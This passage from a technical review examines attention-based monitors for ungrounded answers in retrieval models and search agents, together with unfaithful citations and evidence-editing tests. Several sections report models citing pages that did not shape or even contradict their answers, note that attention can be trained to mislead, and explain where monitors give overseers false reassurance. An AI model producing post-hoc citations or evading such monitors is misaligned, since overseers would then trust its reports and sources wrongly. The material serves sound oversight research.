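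Deleting the article isn't enough either, because it doesn't show what the model took from it. *RAG-Stress* (2026) alters the evidence instead, much as Abbas and colleagues did with dates, and checks whether the model adopts exactly the wrong answer that the edit supports. In the PayPal case, one could change both names in the current article, replacing "Lores" with the invented name "Quill" and "Chriss" with "Oster". One would then run the edited article again with the later feed-forward layers weakened, as Sun and colleagues did when they tried to reduce hallucinations. If the model originally answered "Chriss", the three explanations predict different results:

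| Explanation | Answer after the names change | Probability of "Quill", compared with no article | Answer with memory also weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread | "Oster" | may rise | "Oster" |
| Overruled | "Chriss" | rises | "Quill" |
| Unused | "Chriss" | unchanged | not "Quill" |

When a model makes a real error, it may misread a number and produce one that appears nowhere in the article, so the test would have to count any answer that changes with the edit. Weakening feed-forward layers can damage the model generally, so the experiment would need a comparison that weakens other layers by the same amount. If another document, rather than the model's memory, could have overridden the article, as the obsolete records might have done in Allchin's tests, the researchers would remove that document instead of weakening the feed-forward layers.

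They would also record the attention on the article in every original run, including those with correct answers. If some heads' weights differed consistently among the misread, overruled and unused cases, an overseer could use those heads to diagnose errors without editing any documents. If the weights overlapped heavily, the overseer could learn only that the model had found the article, even from a well-chosen head.

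## How well do attention-based checks catch ungrounded answers?

Attention weights can be useful to an overseer even when they don't explain an answer. If some heads usually attend less to the documents while the model is making something up, a program can learn that pattern, whatever its cause, and use it to score how likely an answer is to be ungrounded, meaning that it contains something the supplied text does not support. Such a check should be judged by how many ungrounded answers it catches and how many good ones it flags by mistake.

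### Lookback Lens

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, compared each head's attention to the supplied text with its attention to what the model has already written. When the model is about to generate token t of its answer to a prompt of N tokens, they compute for each head

A(context) = (1/N) Σ αᵢ, over the N tokens of the prompt

A(new) = (1/(t − 1)) Σ αⱼ, over the t − 1 tokens generated so far

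lookback ratio = A(context) / (A(context) + A(new))

Suppose the prompt has 1,000 tokens, the model has written 50, and a head puts 0.8 of its weight on the prompt and 0.2 on the answer so far. The average weight per token is 0.0008 for the prompt and 0.004 for the answer, so the ratio is 0.0008/0.0048, or about 0.17. If the head's weights are still split 0.8 to 0.2 after 200 tokens of answer, the ratio is about 0.44. The ratio therefore depends partly on how much the model has written. The first token of the prompt is also included as context, so an attention sink there looks like attention to the documents. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that sinks in the prompt reflect a collapse of attention rather than reliable grounding.

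Chuang and colleagues averaged the ratio of each of Llama-2-7B's 1,024 heads over a stretch of the answer, then gave the averages to a simple classifier, logistic regression:

P(the stretch is supported) = σ(Σₕ wₕ rₕ + b)

Here rₕ is the average ratio of head h, wₕ is a learned coefficient, b is a learned constant, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. For training, the model summarised 1,000 news articles and answered the 2,655 Google questions from the 2023 *Lost in the Middle* test. GPT-4o then marked the parts of each response that the source text did not support. In a sample of 70 summaries, its judgements agreed with human ones 97% of the time.

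Most studies of these checks report the AUROC, the same measure as the AUC used earlier. Here it is the chance that the check scores a random ungrounded answer as more suspicious than a random grounded one. The table shows AUROCs for classifiers trained on one task and tested on the other. The hidden-state classifier uses the language model's internal vectors at layer 28. The entailment model uses only the two texts and predicts whether one implies the other.

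| Check | Summaries, marked spans | Questions, marked spans | Summaries, 8-token windows | Questions, 8-token windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | 0.853 | 0.820 | 0.661 | 0.660 |
| Hidden states | 0.836 | 0.847 | 0.577 | 0.588 |
| Entailment model | 0.766 | 0.586 | 0.571 | 0.618 |

Marked spans require someone to divide the answer beforehand into parts that are either entirely supported or entirely unsupported. Nobody does this for a new answer, so the columns for eight-token windows are closer to real use. In those columns, Lookback Lens is right in about two comparisons out of three. It beats the hidden-state classifier only on unfamiliar tasks. On windows from the training task, the hidden-state classifier reached 0.973 and 0.952, compared with 0.871 and 0.853 for Lookback Lens.

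Many heads had a negative learned coefficient, so for those heads, more attention to the model's own words rather than the document was a sign that the text was supported. On marked spans in summaries, the 100 heads with the most positive coefficients had an AUROC of 0.754 on their own, and the 100 with the most negative had 0.744. Chuang and colleagues conjecture that the negative heads keep the answer consistent with itself.

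Lookback Lens can also improve answers. The model wrote eight candidate continuations at a time and kept the one that Lookback Lens rated highest. On a second set of news articles, the share of summaries that GPT-4o judged correct rose from 49.0% to 58.6%. Choosing with the entailment model, which had trained on about 700 times as many examples as Lookback Lens, gave 59.0%.

### What later checks read

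*AggTruth* (Matys, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025) uses only the attention on the supplied passage, excluding the question and instructions. The simplest of its four variants measures the total attention each head places on the passage. The others measure how a head spreads its attention over the passage, or how much its pattern differs from those of other heads in the same layer.

Matys and colleagues also noticed that a model computes its attention weights before it chooses the next token, so the weights at that step are the same whether it then picks "Lores" or "Chriss". They therefore use the weights from the following step to describe each token, because the chosen token is then part of the input.

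On Llama-2-7B, the simplest variant of AggTruth was trained on summaries and tested on two sets of questions, where it had AUROCs of 0.724 and 0.660. Lookback Lens, retrained with AggTruth's prompt, had 0.523 and 0.521, barely better than guessing. Chuang and colleagues had reported 0.660 for Lookback Lens when it was trained on summaries and tested on questions, so the lookback ratio may be sensitive to how the prompt is worded. When the two checks were trained on questions and tested on summaries, their AUROCs differed by only about 0.03. On Llama-3.1-8B, another variant of AggTruth and a hidden-state classifier each did best on one of the two question sets.

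*Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2025) presents TOHA, a method that measures how far the answer is from the prompt. TOHA defines the distance between two tokens as 1 minus the attention weight between them, but sets the distance between any two prompt tokens to 0. To score an attention head, it finds the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every answer token to the prompt, directly or through other answer tokens, and divides that length by the number of answer tokens.

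TOHA treats the distance between two tokens as 1 minus the attention weight between them. In this example, the answer is "Enrique Lores" and each name counts as one token. In one head, "Enrique" gives a weight of 0.6 to a word in the current PayPal article, and "Lores" gives 0.5 to "Enrique" and 0.3 to the article, so the distances are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. The shortest way to connect both names to the prompt links "Enrique" to the article and "Lores" to "Enrique", for a total of 0.9. Dividing by the two tokens gives a score of 0.45. A higher score suggests that the answer is less grounded. TOHA averages the scores of at most ten heads, and about 50 labelled answers are enough to choose them.

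The chosen heads are often among the model's strongest copying heads. In ungrounded answers, they frequently attend to the first token, much as Wu and colleagues' retrieval heads did when a model made up its answer. The first token is part of the prompt, so attending to it also shortens the distance. These heads therefore presumably concentrate their weight on single tokens even more in grounded answers.

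Bazarova and colleagues compared TOHA with checks that read no attention. One uses the model's uncertainty about its next token. Another, SelfCheckGPT, asks the model again and compares the answers, in this case with a single extra answer. These are the AUROCs for Mistral-7B:

| Check | Web questions | Conversational questions | Reading questions | News summaries | One-sentence summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
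| TOHA | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Next-token uncertainty | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.66 |

TOHA did much better than the alternatives on two kinds of questions, but not on summaries. On newer models, it no longer did best on conversational questions. SelfCheckGPT scored 0.91 and TOHA 0.84 on Llama-3.1-8B, while next-token uncertainty scored 0.85 and TOHA 0.79 on Qwen2.5-7B. ReDeEP, which combines attention with feed-forward activity, did worse than TOHA in nearly every test.

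HeadEntropy, from Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, ignores where the attention goes and measures only how widely it is spread:

spread = 1 − Σⱼ αⱼ²

For the head with weights of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 in the first PayPal example, the spread is 1 − (0.49 + 0.0625 + 0.0025), or about 0.45, and it would be the same if the two articles swapped weights. The idea is that training sharpens the attention patterns behind well-learned associations, so diffuse attention suggests that the model hasn't learned the relevant association well. The spread, averaged over all heads, predicts wrong answers without training on labelled examples. The next table compares it with the lookback ratio, also averaged over all heads, and with next-token uncertainty. The AUROCs are averages over five models, except for HotpotQA, where one model has no result.

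| Questions | HeadEntropy | Mean lookback ratio | Next-token uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.693 | 0.719 | 0.609 |
| HotpotQA (several documents) | 0.668 | 0.596 | 0.657 |
| MedMCQA (medicine) | 0.806 | 0.596 | 0.684 |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 0.632 | 0.645 | 0.578 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 0.879 | 0.376 | 0.700 |
| Average | 0.736 | 0.586 | 0.646 |

HeadEntropy's lead comes mostly from medicine and mathematics, where the model has no document to copy from. On HotpotQA, the dataset closest to RAG, HeadEntropy is only 0.011 ahead of a measure that doesn't use attention. The comparison also puts Lookback Lens at a disadvantage, because it was designed to learn a coefficient for each head. With classifiers trained and tested on the same questions, HeadEntropy averaged 0.867, hidden states 0.868 and Lookback Lens 0.818. On other questions, these averages fell by 0.131,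 0.299 and 0.176, respectively.

### Finding the unsupported words

An overseer often wants to know which words of a long answer are unsupported. *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features* (Ogasa and Arase, 2025) tested how well attention-based checks find them. It used RAGTruth, a dataset in which annotators marked every unsupported span in responses from six models. Llama-3-8B read each document and response, and the checks used its attention weights. The paper scored the checks by token-level F1.

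| Check | Questions | Descriptions of structured data | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens, 8-token windows | 0.205 | 0.006 | 0 |
| Ogasa and Arase | 0.563 | 0.553 | 0.427 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.597 | 0.504 | 0.416 |

Lookback Lens failed because unsupported tokens are rare, and the classifier learned to label almost every token "supported". AUROC may not reveal this failure because it depends only on how a check ranks the tokens. A check can rank them fairly well and still flag none of them at its normal threshold.

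Ogasa and Arase's own method, one of the better attention-based checks, uses only the attention among the tokens of the response, not attention to the evidence. It measures how much attention each token receives, how evenly that attention comes from the later tokens, and how evenly the token distributes its own attention. The model fine-tuned to point out unsupported passages from the text did about as well overall. In summaries where at most 2% of the tokens were unsupported, both methods scored 0.

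### Moving a check to another model

Chuang and colleagues tested their classifier, trained on a smaller model, on Llama-2-13B. They first had to fit a mapping from the larger model's 1,600 heads to the smaller model's 1,024. On marked spans in summaries, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.735, compared with 0.840 for one trained on Llama-2-13B itself.

*LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) shows why a direct transfer fails. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers of 32 heads, so each head in one model can be paired with the head in the same position in the other. For the same unsupported token, the lookback features of the paired heads had a correlation of only 0.04. Head 13 in layer 30 had nearly the highest value in Llama and almost zero in Mistral. Other unsupported tokens gave the same result. This is unsurprising, because swapping two heads in a layer, along with the weights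 that process their outputs, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. The numbering of heads is therefore arbitrary, so coefficients learned for one model's heads don't apply to another's.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues address this problem with a neural network whose output does not depend on the order of heads within a layer and which is designed not to rely on a layer's absolute position. The network represents tokens as points in a graph and attention weights as links between them. It also takes as input the model's probability for each token it wrote. They trained the network on RAGTruth answers from five models and tested it on a sixth, repeating this until each of the six had been the test model. Its average AUROC was 0.694, compared with 0.598 for token probabilities alone, 0.515 for Lookback Lens, and 0.571 for Lookback Lens with heads matched by a separate procedure.

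Only part of LEMON's performance comes from attention. A version that learned from token probabilities without any attention weights had an AUROC of 0.645, so attention added about 0.05. In another test, on ten other models and two new sets of questions, LEMON had an AUROC of 0.677, compared with 0.538 for token probabilities. But those models answered from parametric memory, without documents, so the test measured detection of factual errors rather than ungrounded answers. Running LEMON while Llama-2-13B generated its answer added 6% to 8% to the time per token.

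### Getting hold of the weights

Part of that extra time comes from switching to slower attention code. The fast code that most systems use, such as FlashAttention, processes the input in blocks and keeps only running totals, so it never stores the attention weights. Storing them takes about a gigabyte of memory for one layer of 32 heads at 4,000 tokens, and tens of gigabytes at 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. AT2 avoids this by later recomputing the weights it needs.

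*FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues, 2026) instead computes the statistics inside the fast code, which already keeps a running total of the exponentials in the softmax formula. Dividing a second total, for the prompt tokens only, by the first gives the attention mass on the prompt. Computing the statistics behind five published checks, including Lookback Lens, in every head of Qwen3-8B made a pass through the model 16% slower at 2,000 tokens and 1.4% slower at 35,000. The code needs a finished answer, so it cannot yet flag ungrounded text while the model is still writing.

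Some layers have no attention weights to check, and faster code doesn't help there. In the hybrid model Jamba-Mini, only one layer in eight uses attention. In RecurrentGemma, about one in three does, and those layers reach back only 2,048 tokens, so a passage further back gets no attention weight from the answer. Matys and colleagues kept their inputs to 4,096 tokens partly because of such limits.

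An attention-based check can still be informative in a model with few attention layers, if those layers do the retrieving. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, switched off attention in Jamba-Mini and two sizes of RecurrentGemma, and all three scored 0% on a needle-in-a-haystack test. In the smaller RecurrentGemma, blocking attention to the needle only while the model wrote its answer lowered accuracy from 50.3% to 3.7%. Checking the few attention layers in these models may therefore be informative, at least when the task is to copy a fact.

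Outsiders usually can't get any weights from commercial models, so Volodichev and colleagues had a small open model, the reader, process the document and the finished answer, and trained a classifier on the reader's internals. This also avoids the transfer problem, because the reader stays the same whichever model wrote the answer. They tried readers of four sizes on three test sets. Adding attention statistics to hidden states or token probabilities significantly improved the F1 score in half of the 12 combinations and never significantly lowered it. With attention and hidden states, a reader with 4 billion parameters scored 0.776 and 0.674 on two of the test sets. Nine models with 4 to 9 billion parameters were also prompted to judge the answers directly, and the best of them scored 0.755 and 0.655. On RAGTruth questions, the prompted judge did better than that reader.

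### What the labels measure

A reader model's attention weights cannot show which passage influenced the answer, because a different model wrote the answer. Such a check still works, but only because its labels concern whether the document supports the answer. In most of these studies, a person or a language model compared the answer with the document and marked what the document did not support. Ostmeier and colleagues compared the answer with a reference answer, so their labels measure correctness. None of these studies produced its labels by removing or altering the evidence.

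When labels record only whether the cited article supports an answer, a correct answer from the model's parametric memory can count as grounded. If a check flags that answer because the attention heads gave the article little weight, the evaluation counts the flag as an error. Training on these labels therefore teaches a check to accept correct answers even when the model didn't use the article it cited.

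A check can score well without using the document. On HaluBench, one of the three test sets, Volodichev and colleagues found that a classifier that only counted words in the answer reached an AUROC of 0.84. They filtered the data to reduce this effect. Without a precaution like this, a high score may mean only that the unsupported answers in a dataset have a recognisable style.

### False alarms when errors are rare

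The AUROC also doesn't depend on how common ungrounded answers are, although this affects how useful an alarm is. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose a system gives 10,000 answers, of which 200 (2%) are ungrounded. A check that catches 70% of the ungrounded answers and wrongly flags 20% of the rest would raise 140 correct flags and 1,960 false ones, so only about 7% of its flags would be right.

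A check with these two rates would have an AUROC of roughly 0.75 or more, better than most of the results above on unfamiliar tasks or models. The same check looks far better where errors are common:

| Share of answers that are ungrounded | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 140 | 1,960 | 7% |
| 5% | 350 | 1,900 | 16% |
| 20% | 1,400 | 1,600 | 47% |
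| 30% | 2,100 | 1,400 | 60% |

Test sets tend to have rates of ungrounded answers like those at the bottom of the table. In RAGTruth, about 30% of the answers to questions and 69% of the descriptions of structured data contain something unsupported. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) puts the rate for retrieval systems in specialised fields at 5% to 20%.

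Even when only 2% of answers are ungrounded, using the check is better than picking answers to review at random. The 2,100 flagged answers include 140 ungrounded ones, compared with about 42 in a random sample of the same size. But the check misses the other 60, which are among the 7,900 unflagged answers. For half of the flags to be right, the check would have to catch the same 140 while wrongly flagging only 1.4% of the grounded answers instead of 20%.

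## What can attention checks tell someone overseeing a search agent?

The checks in the previous section score an answer after the model has received its input text. A search agent also decides what to search for, which pages to open and when to answer, so it can make mistakes before the evidence is in its input.

In the PayPal case, the trouble probably began with the search. Walters and colleagues report that the assistant, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, searched only PayPal's website, using the words "Alex Chriss CEO PayPal leadership". A search for the outdated name is likely to favour pages about Chriss. Luna then answered from snippets, the short extracts a search engine shows with each result, and never opened a page that might have named Lores.

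### Answering without opening a page

Luna often answered from search snippets without opening a page. Walters and colleagues tested it on 225 facts that had changed since 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff reported for any of their models. The facts included footballers' clubs, companies' quarterly revenues and clauses on drug labels. Luna searched every time but opened no page in 53.6% of episodes. Even so, 93.5% of its answers to plain questions were correct, so answering from snippets usually did no harm.

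To compare models, the researchers gave Luna and six configurations of open models the same ten search results for each fact, always including a page with the current answer. The share of episodes in which a model opened no page ranged from 2.6% for gpt-oss-120b to 76.0% for Qwen3-8B. The table pools all seven configurations.

| What the model did | Outdated answers | Citations that contradict the answer |
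|---|---|---|
| Opened no page | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Opened a page but did not cite it | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Cited a page that it had opened | 1.3% | 2.3% |

Models gave outdated answers about five times as often when they opened no page as when they cited one they had opened. Opening more pages might not reduce errors by that much, because the models that opened few pages differed in other ways. Qwen3-8B, for example, opened the fewest pages and was the least accurate on plain questions.

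A separate experiment changed how the evidence reached three models. Each of 50 claims named an athlete's former club, and the models had to say whether the claim was accurate. The table shows how often each model wrongly accepted the claims. The totals vary because some replies were empty.

| Evidence | Gemma-4-31B | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 of 50 | 5 of 30 | 1 of 50 |
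| Search results, with pages to open | 14 of 50 | 11 of 47 | 16 of 49 |
| The athlete's Wikipedia page in the prompt | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 8 of 49 |

Gemma failed 14 times with search, each time without opening a page, and made no errors when it had the page. Its problem was almost entirely that it didn't have the page. Qwen accepted far more outdated claims with search results than with no evidence, perhaps because many snippets still gave the old club. It also accepted eight outdated claims when it had the right page, so missing evidence wasn't its only problem.

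An agent normally receives its question before its pages, so the question's tokens can't attend to the pages. When the researchers repeated the question after every opened page, models found the one outdated line on a fact sheet in 41 of the 157 cases where they had missed it. They reran only the failures, so the models might have found the line in some of these cases on a second attempt anyway.

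### Evidence outside the input

Attention weights exist only for text in the input. If Luna's heads put most of their weight on an outdated snippet about Chriss, an attention-based check could report this accurately without revealing that a newer page was available. Ablation has the same limitation, because it can only remove text that the model received.

Attention checks can't help when the agent never saw the evidence, and how often that happens depends on the subject. Search snippets contained the current text for only five of the 62 facts about drug labels, so an agent that opened no pages had no current text to attend to for the other 57. Snippets about athletes gave the current club for 34 of 47 facts, but they also gave the old club for 33. When snippets conflict, attention might help to show which one the model relied on, although Allchin's models often attended more to an obsolete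 sentence than to the current one they needed.

Some studies describe evidence as unused when it may never have reached the model. *MemTrace* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that remember facts about a user across many conversations. In the failures examined, the needed evidence was reachable about ten times as often as it was missing. But evidence counted as reachable if a simple search program could find the right conversation, even if the failing system had not put that conversation in the model's input. An overseer needs to see the input itself to know whether attention could have revealed the error.

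### How a new fact gains ground and then loses

Walters and colleagues also looked inside three open models to see why a page in the prompt sometimes fails to change the answer. They gave each model a short fact sheet that named an athlete's former club, then asked for the current one. A second version of the prompt added the athlete's current Wikipedia page. After each layer, they converted the internal vector at the answer position into scores for possible next tokens, as if that layer were the last. This method, the logit lens, shows roughly which club the model favours at that layer.

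In one example, the fact sheet listed Anthony Gordon at Newcastle United and the Wikipedia page listed him at Barcelona. Adding the page changed Qwen3-8B's answer from Newcastle to Barcelona. At layer 35, Barcelona's score rose by 15.59 and Newcastle's fell by 5.96. Given the same prompt, gpt-oss-20b still answered Newcastle.

The next table shows the average changes over the upper third of layers. The scores have a different scale in each model, so they are comparable only within a model.

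| Model | Answer with the page | Cases | Change in new club's score | Change in old club's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | New club | 62 | +19.0 | −21.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Old club | 9 | +5.7 | −0.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | New club | 23 | +2.3 | −2.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Old club | 34 | +0.9 | −0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | New club | 40 | +9.5 | −7.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Old club | 13 | +3.4 | −2.4 |

When Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b failed, the new club typically led early in the upper layers, but the old club overtook it in the last few layers. In Gemma's nine failures, the old club rose first and stayed ahead.

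Walters and colleagues conclude that the page promotes the new club but doesn't suppress the old one enough. This conclusion fits Gemma best. In the other two models, both effects shrank to between a third and two-fifths of their usual size, so the page may have had less influence overall. The Jacobian lens, a second tool of the same kind, supports the conclusion better, because by its measure suppression shrank more than promotion in all three models.

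These readings are not attention weights, and the researchers didn't alter the internal vectors to test what caused the failures. The old club also appeared in the prompt, so the page wasn't competing only with the model's parametric memory. Still, the page raised the new club's score even when the model answered with the old one. An attention-based check that detected this effect would have been correct, but it would have wrongly suggested that the model's answer followed the page.

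### Citations that come after the answer

In the controlled tests, models sometimes cited pages that contradicted their answers, even though a citation seems to show an overseer which page an answer came from. When questions asked for sources, the cited page contradicted the answer in 27 of 33 citations for outdated answers, but only 6 of 694 for current ones. A perfect check of whether cited pages support their claims would therefore have raised 33 flags, 27 of them for outdated answers. An automatic check would do worse, since people decided the difficult cases here.

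Researchers call citations "unfaithful" in two senses, and the difference matters to an overseer. Walters and colleagues use the word when the cited page contradicts the answer, and so fails to support it. Wallat and colleagues use it when the page didn't influence the answer, as when a model answers from parametric memory and then cites a page that agrees, which they call post-rationalization.

Some systems are designed to write the answer first and then run a separate search for supporting pages, so their citations can't show what the model relied on. Prompting a model to cite as it writes makes faithful citations possible but doesn't guarantee them.

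The best-known figure on the subject, that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful, comes from the experiment described earlier, in which researchers took phrases from Command R+'s answers and inserted them into other documents. In one case, they added "Carl Weathers" to an article about a speech by Richard Nixon, and the model cited the article. They counted only the 63% to 70% of cases in which the model repeated the original phrase.

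| Document that received the phrase | Cases counted | Cited afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant, but not cited before | 476 | 57% |
| Cited before for another statement | 525 | 55% |
| Random | 936 | 12% |

The 57% is therefore a share of altered documents, not of the citations the model normally writes. It also comes from one model on one set of questions. In about a fifth of the cases behind it, the model could produce the phrase from the altered document alone, so the document may have been more informative than assumed. How often Command R+ invents a justification in ordinary use remains unknown.

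Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model answering from memory should omit the citation or name its memory as the source. This would help an overseer only if the model could reliably identify where its answer came from, which is the same problem the overseer faces.

### Editing one statement as a spot test

An overseer can test a citation by changing the cited page. *RAG-Stress* does this with questions that a model answers correctly without documents. It changes one statement in a supporting passage and counts how often the model switches to the wrong answer that the edit supports. In one case, the edit replaced "Tomb Raider" with "Uncharted".

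The test used two instructions. The strict one made the documents the main source of truth, even if they seemed mistaken. The soft one allowed the model to trust its own knowledge over them. On a set of trivia questions, averaged over three positions of the edited statement, the models adopted the planted answer at these rates:

| Systems | Strict instruction | Soft instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Seven large models, run through their online interfaces | 22% | 10% |
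| Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters | 37% | 25% |
| Four agents trained to search | 48% | 38% |

The search agents followed the altered text most often. That makes it more likely that their answers come from the pages they receive, but also makes them easier to mislead. The comparison is rough because each system was tested only on questions it could already answer. The agents also worked from fixed evidence with live search off, so they could not look for a second source.

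When an answer switches to the planted name, the edit almost certainly influenced it, because nothing else in the input changed. The overseer should also rerun the original text, since some systems give different answers on repeated runs. If the answer doesn't switch, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have relied on memory, another page may have contradicted the edit, or the edit may have been implausible. *RAG-Stress* explicitly draws no conclusions about internal attention from these outputs.

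A low rate isn't necessarily bad either, because a model that rejects a false statement may be doing what its operator wants. In a separate comparison of two small models, the strict instruction raised the rate of planted answers by 14.0 and 9.7 percentage points but didn't clearly help the models correct their original wrong answers. Telling an agent to trust its documents more therefore isn't a safe remedy for unfaithful citations.

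### Four checks on the same answer

An overseer has at least four ways to check an answer, and they cover different parts of the path from search to answer.

| Check | What it can show | What it misses | Cost | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log of pages opened | Which results and pages the model received | Whether the model used them, and whether they are current | Almost none | The agent's record of searches and pages |
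| Support check on citations | Whether the cited text backs the claim | Whether that text influenced the answer, and whether a newer page contradicts it | One reading per citation, by a person or a model | The answer and saved copies of the cited pages |
| Attention readings | Which parts of the input the chosen heads attended to | Unopened pages, some indirect routes, and the effect on the answer | Less than half a pass with AT2 after training; slower code in some systems | The model's internals and tested heads |
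| Removing or editing evidence | Whether the answer depends on a particular text | Unopened pages, and duplicates if removed one at a time | At least one more run per change | A saved input and the ability to rerun the model |

In the PayPal case, the clearest warning is in the log, which shows 18 results and no opened page. A support check would probably pass the citation, since the outdated article presumably names Chriss as chief executive. Attention readings might show a high weight on the snippet from PayPal's site, which an overseer could take as a good sign. Removing the snippet might change the answer, which would confirm that the agent had relied on it.

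Three of the four checks could thus correctly find that the answer was grounded, even though its source was outdated. This case is awkward for any grounding check because someone would have to open another page or search again to discover that Lores had taken over.

The log also works surprisingly well as a simple filter for outdated answers. In the pooled results from the controlled tests, models gave 112 outdated answers out of 2,988, and 87 of the 112 came from episodes in which the model opened no page. Flagging every such episode would therefore catch 78% of the outdated answers, but it would also wrongly flag 1,279 others, about 44% of the answers that were not outdated. This gives an AUROC of roughly 0.67, similar to many of the attention-based checks on unfamiliar tasks. The scores aren't directly comparable, because the log check predicts outdated answers and the attention-based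 checks predict unsupported ones. Still, an attention-based check should have to beat this score to justify getting access to a model's internals.

Checking an answer with a second model is a weaker safeguard than it seems. When Luna had given an outdated answer in its normal setting, models in the controlled tests gave an outdated answer to the same prompt 12.9% of the time, compared with 5.0% when Luna had been right. Some questions are evidently hard for many models, so agreement between two agents is not independent confirmation.

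Removing evidence is more complicated for an agent than for a model with fixed documents. Suppose an early snippet about Chriss led the agent to search for his name, and that search produced the answer. If the overseer deletes the snippet but keeps everything else, the answer may stay the same. But if the agent starts again without the snippet, it may search for something else and find Lores. The first test measures the snippet's direct influence on the final answer. The second also includes its influence on the search, but live search results may have changed in the meantime, so the overseer would need saved results for both tests. Attention readings from the answer step could miss the snippet's effect on the search, so the overseer would also need readings from every step where the agent wrote a query.

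### Attention as a first filter

The strongest argument for attention checks is that they could make ablation practical. Suppose an agent gives 10,000 answers a day and reads 20 pages for each. Testing every page by deletion takes 21 passes per answer, or 210,000 in total. Scoring all the answers with something like AT2 takes at most 5,000. The overseer could then select the 1,000 answers whose cited pages scored lowest and run five passes on each: one with the full input, three with one of the three leading pages removed, and one with all three removed. This would add 5,000 passes, bringing the total to 10,000, less than a twentieth of the number needed to test every page.

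There are reasons to expect a filter for cited passages that received little attention to work reasonably well. AT2's scores come close to those of ablation on the tasks where Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested it. The filter would also rely on low attention from retrieval heads, which seems to be better evidence that a model didn't use a passage than high attention is that it did. It would be aimed at post-rationalized citations, which pass a support check and can't be detected from a log when the agent opened the page.

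The argument against the filter is that an overseer will be tempted to treat the other 9,000 answers as verified, when the check found only that certain heads attended to the cited page. The head that Basu and colleagues studied kept attending to an altered passage while the model answered from memory. An agent that repeats an outdated snippet would also tend to pass, because it does rely on the text it cites. The filter would therefore reassure the overseer in the situation where search agents most often produced outdated answers.

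Wallat and colleagues cite early evidence that explanations can increase users' trust even when they are misleading, although they note that nobody had yet confirmed this for citations. A coloured display of attention over a source page could similarly increase a reviewer's trust. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) showed in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* that developers can train models to produce misleading attention.

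A filter is easier to justify if low attention can send an answer for further tests but high attention can never exempt one. In the example, the overseer could also pick 100 of the 9,000 unflagged answers at random and delete their pages one by one. That would take another 2,100 passes and give a rough estimate of how often the filter misses an answer that did not depend on its cited page. If the sample contained 10 such answers, about 900 of the 9,000 would probably have the same problem. Without this sample, the overseer could not tell whether the filter worked on the agent's current pages and questions. If the log shows that the agent opened no pages for an answer, that answer should still get a second search, whatever its attention scores.

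### Who can read the weights

Anyone who runs an open model on their own machines can record its attention weights, though this takes extra computation and memory. Walters and colleagues ran their search experiments on open models through hosting companies, but they needed the models' weights to look at individual layers. Customers of a closed model usually receive only its output and perhaps a record of its searches, not its attention weights. Volodichev and colleagues' reader model doesn't solve this, because its attention weights are not the agent's.

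The developer of a closed model can read everything and can give outsiders access. In late 2026, two leading developers began to admit outside assessors, although mainly for other purposes. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access, which might extend to model internals, for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was about how much AI speeds up the company's research, not how its models use documents. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so giving an assessor access doesn't necessarily give the public anything to check.

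OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Only Goodfire's arrangement clearly involves looking inside models. Goodfire will "analyze model internals", mainly to monitor and debug training, according to OpenAI's statement as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Its findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. METR will be able to sample from versions of a model saved during training and read monitoring records.

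The other two assessors are asking narrower questions about behaviour. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert attempts to align or control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce's staff can read the models' unedited reasoning and many transcripts, but the published terms do not mention attention weights or other internal activity. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

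These arrangements show that a developer can let outsiders study a closed model's internals, but they don't let a hospital or bank that uses a search agent read the agent's attention weights. A developer could instead compute an influence score for each source inside its own system and return the scores with the answer. It could use AT2, for example, to do this without releasing the weights. The customer would have to trust the developer's choice of attention heads, but could test the scores by editing saved pages, asking the question again and checking whether the pages that changed the answer were the ones with the highest scores.
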